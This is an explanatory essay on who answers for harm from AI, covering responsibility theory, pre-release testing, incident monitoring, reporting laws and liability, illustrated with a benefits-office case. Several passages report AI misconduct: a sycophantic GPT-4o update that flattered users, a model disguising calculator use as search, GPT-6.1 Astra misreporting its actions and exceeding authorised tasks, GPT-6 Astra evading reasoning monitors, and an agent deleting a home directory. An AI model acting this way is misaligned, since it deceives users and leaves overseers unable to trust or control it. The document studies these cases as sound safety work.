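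Deborah Johnson's *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) argues that a gap in responsibility opens if people choose to build and release machines that nobody can control, and accept that nobody will answer for them. Complexity alone does not create the gap. People could instead settle who is responsible while the technology is still being developed. Engineers who cannot predict how a machine will behave at least know that they cannot, and they can be held responsible for releasing it anyway.

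Releasing an unpredictable machine is not always careless, so Johnson's answer does not cover every case. Suppose a team tests a system thoroughly, the benefits are large, the remaining risk is small, and the system still kills someone in a way no test suggested. Johnson can point to people who chose to release it, but they chose well. If blame requires fault, nobody is to blame, and a smaller version of Matthias's gap remains.

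#### Does responsibility require control?

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), in a passage that Lima and colleagues quote, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggest that a "person of sufficiently high standing" could accept responsibility for what autonomous machines do. The person would accept it before the machine goes into use, including for actions that nobody can foresee. Lima and colleagues see the same approach in carmakers that have promised to take responsibility for any accidents their self-driving cars cause. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, Chateigner (2026) likewise wants militaries to name the people accountable for an AI system, but concludes from a review of eight cases from 1988 to 2025 that no single safeguard is enough.

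A general who accepts responsibility for a robot by signing for it does not become blameworthy for what it does, just as a woman who offers to go to prison for her brother's burglary does not become a burglar. But the signature does create duties to explain, to compensate and perhaps to resign. It also gives the general a reason to ask hard questions before signing, and if nobody senior will sign, that is good reason to doubt the machine. The danger is that an organisation will choose a signatory who has an impressive title but no power to stop the release.

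Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) argues that responsibility comes in several kinds and that people's ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cover new technology. Someone may have to give reasons for a harm even if it reflects badly on nobody's character. Lechterman's *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (2021) similarly reads Nissenbaum as saying that people can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a piece of technology has done without being responsible for it.

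That is right, but it does not quite answer Matthias. He worried that blame would be unfair, and finding someone who must explain a harm does not show that blaming them would be fair. Tigard does show that the gap, if there is one, matters less than it first appears. Most of what the cleaner needs (an explanation, her money, a correction to the system) does not depend on finding a guilty person.

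Luciano Floridi goes furthest in separating responsibility from fault. *Faultless responsibility* (2016) is about good or bad outcomes that result from morally neutral acts. For example, suppose one team builds a benefits system using old case files because it has them, another picks a standard training objective, and an office switches on automatic suspensions. Nobody has done anything wrong, but together they cut off honest claimants. Floridi would by default assign full responsibility to everyone whose act contributed, whatever they intended. He borrows the idea partly from strict liability in law, and wants everyone to know the rule beforehand so that they have a reason to watch the result.

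Floridi's default is harsh on junior people, because someone paid by the hour to label case files would start with the same responsibility as the chief executive. He allows exceptions, but deciding who deserves one means working out who knew what and who could have changed what, which brings back the problem of many hands.

### A harm that was certain to happen to somebody

We can test all these positions on a version of the benefits case. The data scientist who set the threshold at 70 knew from the test results that the model would wrongly suspend about 2 per cent of claims, or 800 households a year. Suppose he also knew from other offices that one in 200 wrongly suspended households loses its home. The cleaner's payment stopped and she lost her flat. When he set the threshold, he had never heard of her and did not know that the model gave high scores to people with irregular hours.

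For any one claim, the risk of this outcome was tiny:

0.02 × 1/200 = 1 in 10,000

Over 40,000 claims, the expected number of lost homes is four. If the cases are independent of one another, the chance that no household at all loses its home in the first year is

(1 − 1/10,000)^40,000 ≈ e^−4 ≈ 2%

He could therefore have been 98 per cent sure that somebody would lose her home, even though any particular claimant was very unlikely to. In a small office with 400 claims a year, the same model and threshold would have carried a 4 per cent chance that anyone would lose a home. Scale affected how sure the data scientist could be that somebody would be harmed, but it did not raise the risk to the cleaner.

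Does that kind of knowledge satisfy the knowledge condition for moral responsibility?

Knowing the rate of a harm is enough to meet the condition, even without knowing who will be harmed. Someone who drops a brick from a bridge onto a busy motorway does not know whose car it will hit, and nobody accepts that as an excuse. The condition matters because people should be able to take a harm into account when they decide, and they can do that if they know the rate. The data scientist could have compared 800 wrongful suspensions at a threshold of 70 with a lower number at 75.

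The forecast must be specific enough to guide a decision. Knowing that all software goes wrong somehow gives no reason to choose one threshold over another. The data scientist knew the kind of harm, its approximate rate and a choice that would change it. He did not know that the errors would keep falling on people with irregular hours. Whether he is to blame for that pattern depends on whether he should have looked for it. He could have checked in an afternoon by comparing error rates for people with steady and uneven incomes.

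Foreseeing a harm does not by itself make someone at fault for it. Road engineers know that people will die on their roads, and vaccine makers expect a few bad reactions. If clerks wrongly suspended 1,200 households each year before the software arrived, the data scientist foresaw 800 harms but reduced the total by 400. That is a good defence, unless a simple precaution such as a two-day hold would have prevented most of the 800 as well. The lower total also does not help the cleaner, who may be someone the clerks would have paid.

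None of these philosophers discussed this case, so the verdicts below are applications of their views.

| Position | Is the data scientist to blame? | Who owes the cleaner something? |
|---|---|---|
| Jonas | Yes, if he neglected to find out what he could have known | Anyone whose decisions reach that far owes her foresight |
| Nissenbaum | Yes, if the threshold was a faulty choice; "expected error" is no excuse | Those at fault, and possibly the company even without fault |
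| Matthias | His argument barely applies, since this model does not learn in use; if it did, perhaps not | Possibly nobody |
| Himmelreich | He can be, because he controlled the rate of harm | Those who had authority over the system |
| Johnson | Yes, if releasing the model was careless | The people who chose to build, release and use it |
| Champagne and Tonkens | Not necessarily | Whoever accepted responsibility in advance |
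| Tigard | Perhaps not | Whoever can explain the decision and put it right |
| Floridi | Blame is beside the point | By default, everyone who contributed |

The positions differ most if the threshold was a reasonable choice. Johnson and Nissenbaum then have little reason to blame anyone, while Champagne and Tonkens, Tigard, and Floridi can still give the cleaner someone to turn to.

### Whom managers would hold responsible

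In practice, few companies seem to have chosen among these positions. Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026), which the Wharton School produced with the research firm GBK Collective, found business leaders split over whether to blame the employee, the employee's manager or the risk team. The whole study covered 1,416 leaders and employees of large US companies, according to Business Wire's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026). Entrepreneur reports that about a tenth of respondents were unsure and roughly as many blamed the vendor.

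These may be first reactions more than settled views. Jeremy Korst, who co-led the study, told Bloomberg that when he asked senior leaders about responsibility, the most common answer was that they had never thought about it. The Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh relays his remark in *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, along with a finding that may explain why so few people blamed the vendor. Only 17 per cent of the managers let AI act on its own, subject to supervision or spot checks. The rest have a person approve the action or make the final decision, and that person is the obvious one to ask when something goes wrong.

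Blaming the employee does not always excuse the designer. Entrepreneur describes an employee of a large US retailer who used AI to automate emails to customers. A mistake in the instructions caused the system to send false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. The employee had designed the part that failed, and whoever let the system send emails without a trial run also made a design decision.

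A separate survey, by the consultancy Pearl Meyer, suggests that many companies could not name the person responsible for decisions about AI. *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026) reports that only 34 per cent of top executives found it consistently clear who makes these decisions, compared with 53 per cent of board members. The executives' answer is more worrying because they are presumably closer to the decisions.

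### Santoro's case for looking upstream

Michael Santoro, who teaches management at Santa Clara University, argues in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (2026) that the people who design and authorise a system should answer for it, because those who review its outputs become involved too late. Officials commit what he calls the oversight fallacy when they attach accountability to the visible result, although the judgements that produced it lie in the system's objectives and data.

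He imagines a city that buys a single platform to run its traffic, energy, refuse collection, policing and budget, and lets it set its own intermediate goals. Investment drifts towards neighbourhoods that already do well. Police patrols go where recorded crime is high and find more crime there, which leads to more patrols. No single decision is clearly wrong and nothing has malfunctioned. Residents complain to their elected officials, who cannot explain how the platform made its trade-offs.

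Santoro would have governments set limits before such a system runs: what it may optimise, which data it may use, when it may act alone, and what should trigger a review or a shutdown. He also separates administrative errors, such as poor calibration, from political ones, such as never deciding how to weigh fairness against efficiency. This distinction is the most useful part of his argument. The data scientist can properly answer for whether the model wrongly suspends 2 per cent of claims or 5. But the city council should decide how many honest households may lose their payments for the sake of catching errors. If it never did, the data scientist made that decision by setting the threshold at 70.

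The argument relies on a lot of foresight, though. The loop between patrols and recorded crime may become visible only once the platform is running, so someone still has to look at the results. Santoro implicitly accepts this by including triggers for review.

In the June 2026 article that discussed the Minab strike, Santoro qualified his case for upstream accountability. It assumes that systems are reliable enough for the responsibility placed on them, and he now thinks they are not, at least not yet. He also argues that if a record is out of date, the people who maintain the records should answer for it, but if a system produces a wrong result from accurate information, its designers, testers and authorisers should. His example of such a system is one that detects fighters using one civilian vehicle and then treats every similar vehicle as a target.

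The point about reliability seems to support his original argument. Only people bear responsibility, and those who authorise a system they know to be unreliable bear more of it. But unreliability does make their promises less meaningful, since a council's agreement to a 2 per cent error rate means very little if the true rate might be 10 per cent.

Bad information and bad systems are also harder to separate than Santoro suggests. If a clerk mistypes the cleaner's hours, the clerk made the mistake. But typing errors are as predictable as bugs, and someone at the company decided to let a single unchecked entry stop a payment.

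## Can testing and monitoring show designers the consequences in time?

Designers can meet a duty to find out what their systems do only if they have a way to find out while they can still change something. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, thought this was rarely possible. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) he argued that a technology is easy to change while it is young, but nobody can yet foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are obvious, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Later writers named this the Collingridge dilemma. One of Collingridge's examples is an early Royal Commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads.

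Central updating seems to weaken the second half of the dilemma because it makes changes easy for engineers, though not always for other people. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study of Reddit posts, describes what happened when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, in August 2025. The model was little more than a year old, but some users wrote about losing it in the language of bereavement. OpenAI brought it back temporarily, then retired it permanently in February 2026.

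Organisations can be just as reluctant to give up a system. The Australian government could have switched off Robodebt's income averaging in a day but kept it for years. Providers also cannot update copies of a model that people have already downloaded. When a provider controls its model and is willing to change it, the speed of a repair depends mostly on how soon somebody notices the fault.

### The update that flattered its users

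In April 2025 OpenAI released a harmful update to GPT-4o and reversed it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a frank account of how this happened. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI shapes its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, the company scores them with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was sensible to try because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The update also included fresher data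 and a different use of the model's memory of the user, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The company then tested the new model, which generally did well on the standard sets of test questions. The safety tests concentrated on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. No test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed it as a risk and the company's written rules for its models discourage it.

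Some expert testers who talked to the model before release said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against good scores and satisfied users and chose to release the model, which it now calls the wrong decision.

The A/B test could hardly have corrected the mistake, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. Training had pushed the model towards answers that users approve of, and the test then showed that users approved of them. The testers were useful because they were judging something other than user approval.

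OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Its staff watched the early reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April they began rolling back to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

So the company needed about three days to recognise the fault and two more to remove it. Most of the steps that delay the discovery of a harm were missing. Anyone could see the flattery in a single answer. Users knew which product had produced it and could compare it with the version they had used the week before, and their feedback went directly to the organisation that could change the model. If the same update had instead made the model slightly worse at summarising letters from people with irregular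 incomes, only a few caseworkers would have noticed, and the cleaner in the benefits case would still be waiting.

The problem was also easier to notice because the change was abrupt. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If each had added a fifth of the flattery, probably no one would have reported the problem within a weekend. A rollback also can't undo what people did with the model's encouragement before the update was withdrawn.

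Afterwards OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good. It also admitted that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. This is an example of the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, because the designers had tested the model for the uses they knew about, but people had begun using it in other ways.

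### Replaying old conversations with a new model

One way to keep up with changing uses is to take the test questions from the users themselves. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI. Their method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
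2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
4. Count how often each known kind appears, using fixed grading instructions. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations and compare.

The benefits office could do something similar before adopting a new scoring model. It could run last year's 40,000 claims through the old and new versions and compare whose payments each would have stopped. This could reveal a risk to people with irregular hours even if nobody had predicted it.

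Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four OpenAI models from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving users about the use of tools. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4, the newest model, before looking at the real figures, but made those for the other three in retrospect.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports how often a simulation correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. For forbidden content, the simulation was right 92 per cent of the time when the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's existing tests, which reuse prompts that have caused trouble before, were right 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Those tests don't cover other categories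 of misbehaviour, but across all categories the simulation was right 84 per cent of the time for changes of that size. Its estimates of the rates themselves were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

These figures are less useful for deciding on a release than they appear. They describe the categories where rates turned out to change a lot, and a developer can't know which those are until the model is out. Before release, the developer wants to know how often a predicted jump is real. The simulation was also compared with a very simple baseline, which assumed that every rate would stay as it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat the baseline in 11 of 20 categories and was no better overall. It did beat the baseline in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed substantially.

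The least accurate forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated setting and the live service. They calculate that a perfect copy of the live service would have reduced the largest error for GPT-5.4 to a factor of about 2.5. They have since changed the part of the process they suspect, so results from later releases should show whether they are right.

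Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and a model that behaves well only during tests would pass an ordinary one. This method's simulated conversations are harder to tell from real use. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled nearly all the conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.1 per cent of the simulated conversations and 5.4 per cent of the real ones.

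The method can still miss very rare failures, for the same reason that, under the rule of three, a clean test can't rule them out. OpenAI says it can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, yet a service with 1.2 billion conversations a week would produce 120 of them every week. One way to estimate the rates of rarer failures is to extrapolate from the riskiest queries, as Jones and colleagues did. Another limitation is that the same graders are used to make the forecasts and to check them. If the graders don't recognise some kind of harm, the forecast and the "real" rate will agree, but both will be too low.

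### Harm that no single reply contains

The simulation stops after one reply. The user who started the conversation never reads that reply, so the simulation can't show what they would say next or how they would change over time. A grader can spot a forbidden recipe in a single reply, but emotional dependence develops over many conversations. Suppose a lonely man talks to a chatbot every night for six months and gradually stops seeing his friends. Each reply may be kind and sensible, and a grader who reads any one of them will find nothing wrong.

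Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in early experiments. But their graders judged only the final reply for listed kinds of misbehaviour, so those experiments provide little evidence about harm that develops in a person over time. To simulate the lonely man, the team would need a second model that imitates how he would become more isolated. Checking that model's accuracy would require following real people for months, and the results would be better evidence than the simulation.

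The same limit applies to the benefits office. Running old claims through the new model would show that it suspends the cleaner's payment, but not that she then loses her flat. To find that out, the office has to wait a few months, then contact some of the people whose payments it suspended and ask how they are.

### A model that OpenAI held back

A test result stopped a release in September 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model did not always tell users accurately what it had done, and it went beyond the tasks they had authorised without checking with them.

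The model had also improved in a way that may be related. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says that it was better at finishing tasks instead of giving up early. A company that looked only at completed tasks would have seen progress. The article also says that OpenAI finds it hard to build an agent that pushes through obstacles but respects its limits.

The public record doesn't show that deployment simulation caught the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original report did not name them. OpenAI was using deployment simulation by then. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model it released on 3 September,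 describes a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the model before it.

The decision is an improvement on April 2025, when the company overrode its testers, but it was voluntary, and outsiders don't know the scores or the threshold. Some of OpenAI's graders and monitors read a model's written reasoning to find out what it intends. According to the same safety overview, GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information there, and it sometimes succeeded in evading the monitors when testers instructed it to. OpenAI has added monitoring to all outside use of the model that involves tools, but both the tests and this kind of monitoring depend on the evidence the model leaves.

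### Dividing harm by use

Once a system is in use, people can count the harms it does. The best-known public counts are the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors compile largely from news reports, and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Rowe and colleagues report more than 1,600 entries in the database and more than 17,000 in the monitor. But a count can rise because systems have become more dangerous, because more people use them, or because journalists have become more interested.

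Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose a way to separate the first two. An analyst begins with a precise question about who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and over what period. The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure separately for two periods and compares

harm rate = harmful events ÷ exposure

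They call the trend escalating if both the rate and the exposure are rising, mitigating if exposure rises but the rate falls, concentrating if exposure falls but the rate rises, and receding if both fall. When the data are too weak, the analyst is supposed to say so instead of classifying the trend.

The worked example concerns Americans who turn to chatbots about thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The harmful event is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them.

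| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure: conversations in which users seek support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Harm: conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harm rate | 60% | 33% |

Total harm rose by about two thirds while the harm per conversation fell by nearly half. An engineer can use the rate to judge whether the safeguards improved, but a health service that has to look after the people affected needs to know the total.

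No company publishes these numbers, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated them. They first estimated how many Americans used any chatbot each week, from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They took 0.15 per cent of those users, OpenAI's figure for the share whose conversations contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Then they multiplied the result by OpenAI's failure rates: roughly 60 per cent until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October.

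Those failure rates come from OpenAI's deliberately difficult test conversations, not from ordinary use, so the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably far too high and are not a reliable count of people harmed. The trend is more reliable. If ordinary conversations went wrong a tenth as often as the difficult ones in both years, both totals would shrink tenfold and their ratio would stay the same. But the trend still depends on OpenAI's assessment of its own progress and on the assumption that every other chatbot improved as much. That assumption became more important as OpenAI's share of users fell from about 80 to 60 per cent over the period.

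Annual totals also hide what happened within the year. On the same assumptions, there were about 31,000 bad conversations a week in January 2024:

34 million × 0.0015 × 0.60 ≈ 31,000

In December 2025 there were about 29,000:

243 million × 0.0015 × 0.08 ≈ 29,000

Total harm peaked in July 2025, just before the better models arrived. By the end of 2025 it was back to roughly where it had started, although seven times as many people were using chatbots. Someone who read only the yearly figures would conclude that the total was still climbing. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses a rise and fall within one period.

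The researchers roughly guess that the harm estimates could be off by up to a factor of two and the exposure estimates by up to a factor of 1.5. Allowing for those errors, they give a 59 per cent chance that the trend is mitigating, a 10 per cent chance that it is escalating, and a 32 per cent chance that the direction can't be determined.

News-based databases would have been a poor substitute. After removing duplicates and general articles, the team found one matching case in the OECD's monitor for 2024 and three for 2025. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. An automated reading of those twelve gave an estimate of 10,014 to 110,025 harms, nearly all from two entries that described general patterns, one of which reported OpenAI's own statistics.

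### News reports and mandatory reports

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check how well news coverage tracks real events. California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the news-based AI Incident Database, which held 75 self-driving incidents from 2014 to early 2025. The monthly correlation between the two was only 0.123, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Allowing for delays in news coverage raised it only to 0.199.

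Abraham and colleagues wanted to know whether such poor data could still support decisions. During the Covid pandemic, health agencies could not trust their case counts either, so they sorted outbreaks into broad phases and matched their measures to each. The team proposes six phases for AI incidents:

- No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded a case, which may only mean that nobody has looked.
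- Rare occurrence: a few scattered cases.
- Rapid expansion: incidents grow faster than use, and no effective controls exist.
- Endemic and unmitigated: the rate settles at a high level.
- Endemic and mitigated: cases continue, but less often and with less severe effects.
- Rare and mitigated: controls work, and cases are few and minor.

The team first used statistical rules to assign the phases. It applied them separately to the news data and the mandatory reports, and the two results matched in 15 per cent of months, compared with about 10 per cent expected by chance. The team concludes that a panel of experts should decide on the phase and treat the statistics as one input.

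To demonstrate this, the researchers read the news reports closely and picked out moments when the risk had changed, such as when the company Cruise arrived in California and when it left after an accident. Two of these moments matched important shifts in the official data. This is a weak test because the researchers had already compared the news reports with the official data. A fair test would give the news reports to people who have never seen the official figures.

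There are no official figures for deepfakes (faked images, video or audio of real people). Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents and estimated exposure from the number of bookmarks that programmers had given to eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. After adjusting for that and for media interest, they found a lasting increase from March 2022, about a year before the raw number of reports surged. Under their full set of rules, the period since then counted as "endemic and mitigated". They preferred "unmitigated", because they knew of no outside measure that had reduced the risk at a structural level. The data did not establish which label was correct, and a government would respond quite differently to each.

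The two cases also differ in whether anyone can act after finding a problem. Uber suspended its self-driving tests after the crash in Tempe. Nobody can recall the code for deepfake tools, because people have copied it thousands of times, so early detection is less useful.

### What people post about AI

Users often complain in public long before a journalist or regulator takes an interest. Rowe and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, collected 5.7 million Reddit posts from 1,000 forums between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to pick out 575,000 posts about harms from AI and sort them into 12 categories and 47 narrower ones. A post could belong to several categories. Ordinary frustration with products was the largest category, with 45 per cent of the posts. False or invented answers accounted for 16 per cent and psychological distress for 14 per cent.

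Some of the narrower categories describe problems that experts' lists of AI risks tend to overlook. Delivery drivers and other gig workers complained about unpredictable pay algorithms. Office workers had to clean up after tools that their managers forced on them. Posts about agents increased sharply early in 2026. In one of them, a user came back to find that an agent had deleted an entire home directory.

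Rowe and colleagues say that changes to a product became visible in their data within days. The clearest examples are the waves of grief in August 2025 and February 2026, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. OpenAI learned from the posts how people felt about the change, which is valuable, but it already knew it was withdrawing the model, so it was not discovering an unknown fault.

The data have several biases. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Two researchers checked 50 of the posts that the language model had picked out and found that only 70 per cent were about harm from AI, so perhaps 170,000 of the 575,000 were not. The team chose its forums by how much they discussed AI harms in May and June 2026, the last two months of the study. This made forums that took up the subject late more likely to be included than forums where interest had faded, which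 may exaggerate the growth in complaints over time.

The most serious bias comes from the study's design, which required the language model to leave out posts that did not explicitly mention an AI tool. The gig workers appear because they know that an algorithm sets their pay. The cleaner, if she posted at all, would write that the benefits office had stopped her money, and the model would leave out her post.

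### Who has to report a harm

Neither news reports nor social media can replace records that companies have to keep. The main legal duties in the European Union and the United States are still narrow:

| Duty | Who | Which harms | Deadline | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | None in particular; they must collect and analyse data on how the system performs | Continuous, for as long as the system is in use | Not in practice; it waits for the high-risk rules in December 2027 and August 2028 |
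| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems; deployers must inform the provider and the authorities | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread breaches | Not in practice, for the same reason |
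| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | "Critical safety incidents", such as catastrophic harm, or death or injury from stolen model files or loss of control | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Similar to California's | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred | No; it starts on 1 January 2027 |

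Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has also required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required companies to report AI incidents as such.

Each deadline, however strict it looks, starts only when the company learns of the incident, so a provider that never hears about the cleaner never has to report her case. The duty in Article 72 is therefore the most valuable of these, because it requires providers to look for problems. The article does not specify how, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, so a provider could analyse its servers' response times thoroughly without ever contacting a claimant.

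Many of the harms in earlier sections would fall outside all of these duties. For example, pymetrics' models rejected some applicants for every job, but even when the European rules cover hiring software, a pattern across employers will count only if it breaks the law on fundamental rights. A person who slowly becomes dependent on a companion chatbot may suffer no "serious" harm on any particular day, and the company behind a small chatbot may not have to report anything. The AI Act exempts military systems, so it would not have applied to the strike on the school in Minab even if the strike had happened in Europe. The flattering GPT-4o update would not have had to be reported in California unless it had led to something far worse.

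Affected people have limited ways to report harm themselves. California's Office of Emergency Services must accept reports from the public as well as developers, but only about critical safety incidents. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the Act can complain to a national authority. To do so, the cleaner would have to know that software had scored her claim and suspect that the software broke a rule. Her actual complaint, that she was honest and lost her money, belongs with the benefits office.

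Designers may also learn little from the reports that companies do file. Mengesha and colleagues note that reports under the European rules go to different authorities, none of which has to combine or publish them. None of the three laws requires a company to publish how many people used the system, so even a complete list of incidents would not be enough to calculate the rate of harm. California's rules for self-driving tests are better in this respect because they require companies to report both collisions and miles driven. A benefits office could publish similar figures without waiting for a new law, by reporting each month how many payments its software suspended and how many of those the office later had to restore.

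## How does the law connect a harm to a distant design decision?

Monthly figures on wrongly suspended payments would be most useful to the cleaner if she could use them in court. Liability law can make a company pay for harm to someone it has never dealt with. But judges developed much of this law for accidents such as a collision or an exploding bottle, where the harm is sudden and its source is obvious.

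### What a claimant has to prove

The details vary by country, but a person who sues for compensation usually has to show five things:

- Fault or defect: the defendant was careless, or its product was not safe enough.
- Damage: the claimant suffered a loss of a kind that the law compensates.
- Causation: the fault or defect led to that loss.
- A defendant within reach: the court has power over whoever is liable, and they can pay.
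- Time: the claimant sued before the deadline.

To show that setting the threshold at 70 was careless, the cleaner would need test results that only the company has. The company can blame the office for suspending payments automatically, and the office can blame the company's model. If she lost £200, few lawyers would take the case, even if the same flaw cost 10,000 people £200 each, or £2 million. She may also not learn what happened until the deadline for suing has passed or the company has closed.

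Large numbers cause a further problem with causation. Suppose 100,000 people use a companion chatbot, and 12 of them go to hospital with severe depression in a year when doctors would have expected 8. If the chatbot prevented no cases, it caused about four, but nobody knows which four. For any one patient,

probability that the chatbot caused the illness = (12 − 8) ÷ 12 ≈ 33%

English and American civil courts generally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If a chatbot caused four of 12 patients' illnesses, and there is no other evidence about which four, the probability for each patient is one in three. All 12 would lose, and the company would pay nothing. If the chatbot caused nine of 17 illnesses, the probability would be 53 per cent, and all 17 patients could win, including the eight whose illnesses it did not cause. Evidence about an individual can change these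 odds, so a record of what the chatbot wrote to one patient may decide that patient's case.

### Fault, and liability without fault

Under a fault rule, usually called negligence, the claimant has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care to prevent a foreseeable harm. Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities and to many claims about products, according to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025).

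In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand described a defendant as careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. By the earlier estimate, the benefits software causes about four families to lose their homes each year. Suppose each loss is worth £30,000. A two-day hold would prevent three of the four losses, or £90,000 of harm. If the hold costs £40,000, leaving it out is careless, and a company that has to pay for the harm will install it under either rule.

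Now suppose the hold costs £100,000. Leaving it out is no longer careless, so under a fault rule the four families get nothing. Under strict liability the company owes them £120,000, but it still won't install the hold, because the hold costs more than it saves. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that the two rules can lead to the same level of care, as they do here. But only strict liability makes the company take the remaining harm into account when it decides how widely to sell the product, or whether to sell it at all. Strict liability also rewards a company for finding precautions that no court would have thought of, which matters when only the designers understand the system.

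Both incentives weaken if victims rarely sue. If only one family in eight wins a claim, the company's yearly bill under strict liability falls from £120,000 to £15,000, so even the £40,000 hold would cost more than it saved.

In American law, strict liability for products is also less strict for design defects than for manufacturing defects. A manufacturing defect occurs when one item or batch departs from the normal process. A design defect is a feature that presents more risk than benefit, and weighing the two is close to asking whether the designers took reasonable care. Most claims about AI will concern design, because copies of software are identical and a fault in one is normally a fault in all. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) asks how a risk-benefit test can work where nobody can identify a fault, and considers truly strict liability, like that for manufacturing defects, a viable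 alternative.

English lawyers are more confident about fault. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice backs, published a legal statement on harm from AI in July 2026. According to Mondaq's *AI Liability*, the taskforce thinks AI poses no greater difficulty than earlier technologies did, although it lists supply chains, the scale of harm and the speed of operation as sources of uncertainty. The taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes and negligence to cover much of the rest. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* argues that the more a system can do without people, the more likely its developer is to be liable. This is sensible, because when a system acts alone, nobody else is in a position to take care. But the cleaner has no contract with the company, and she would still need its test results.

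### Europe's new rules for software

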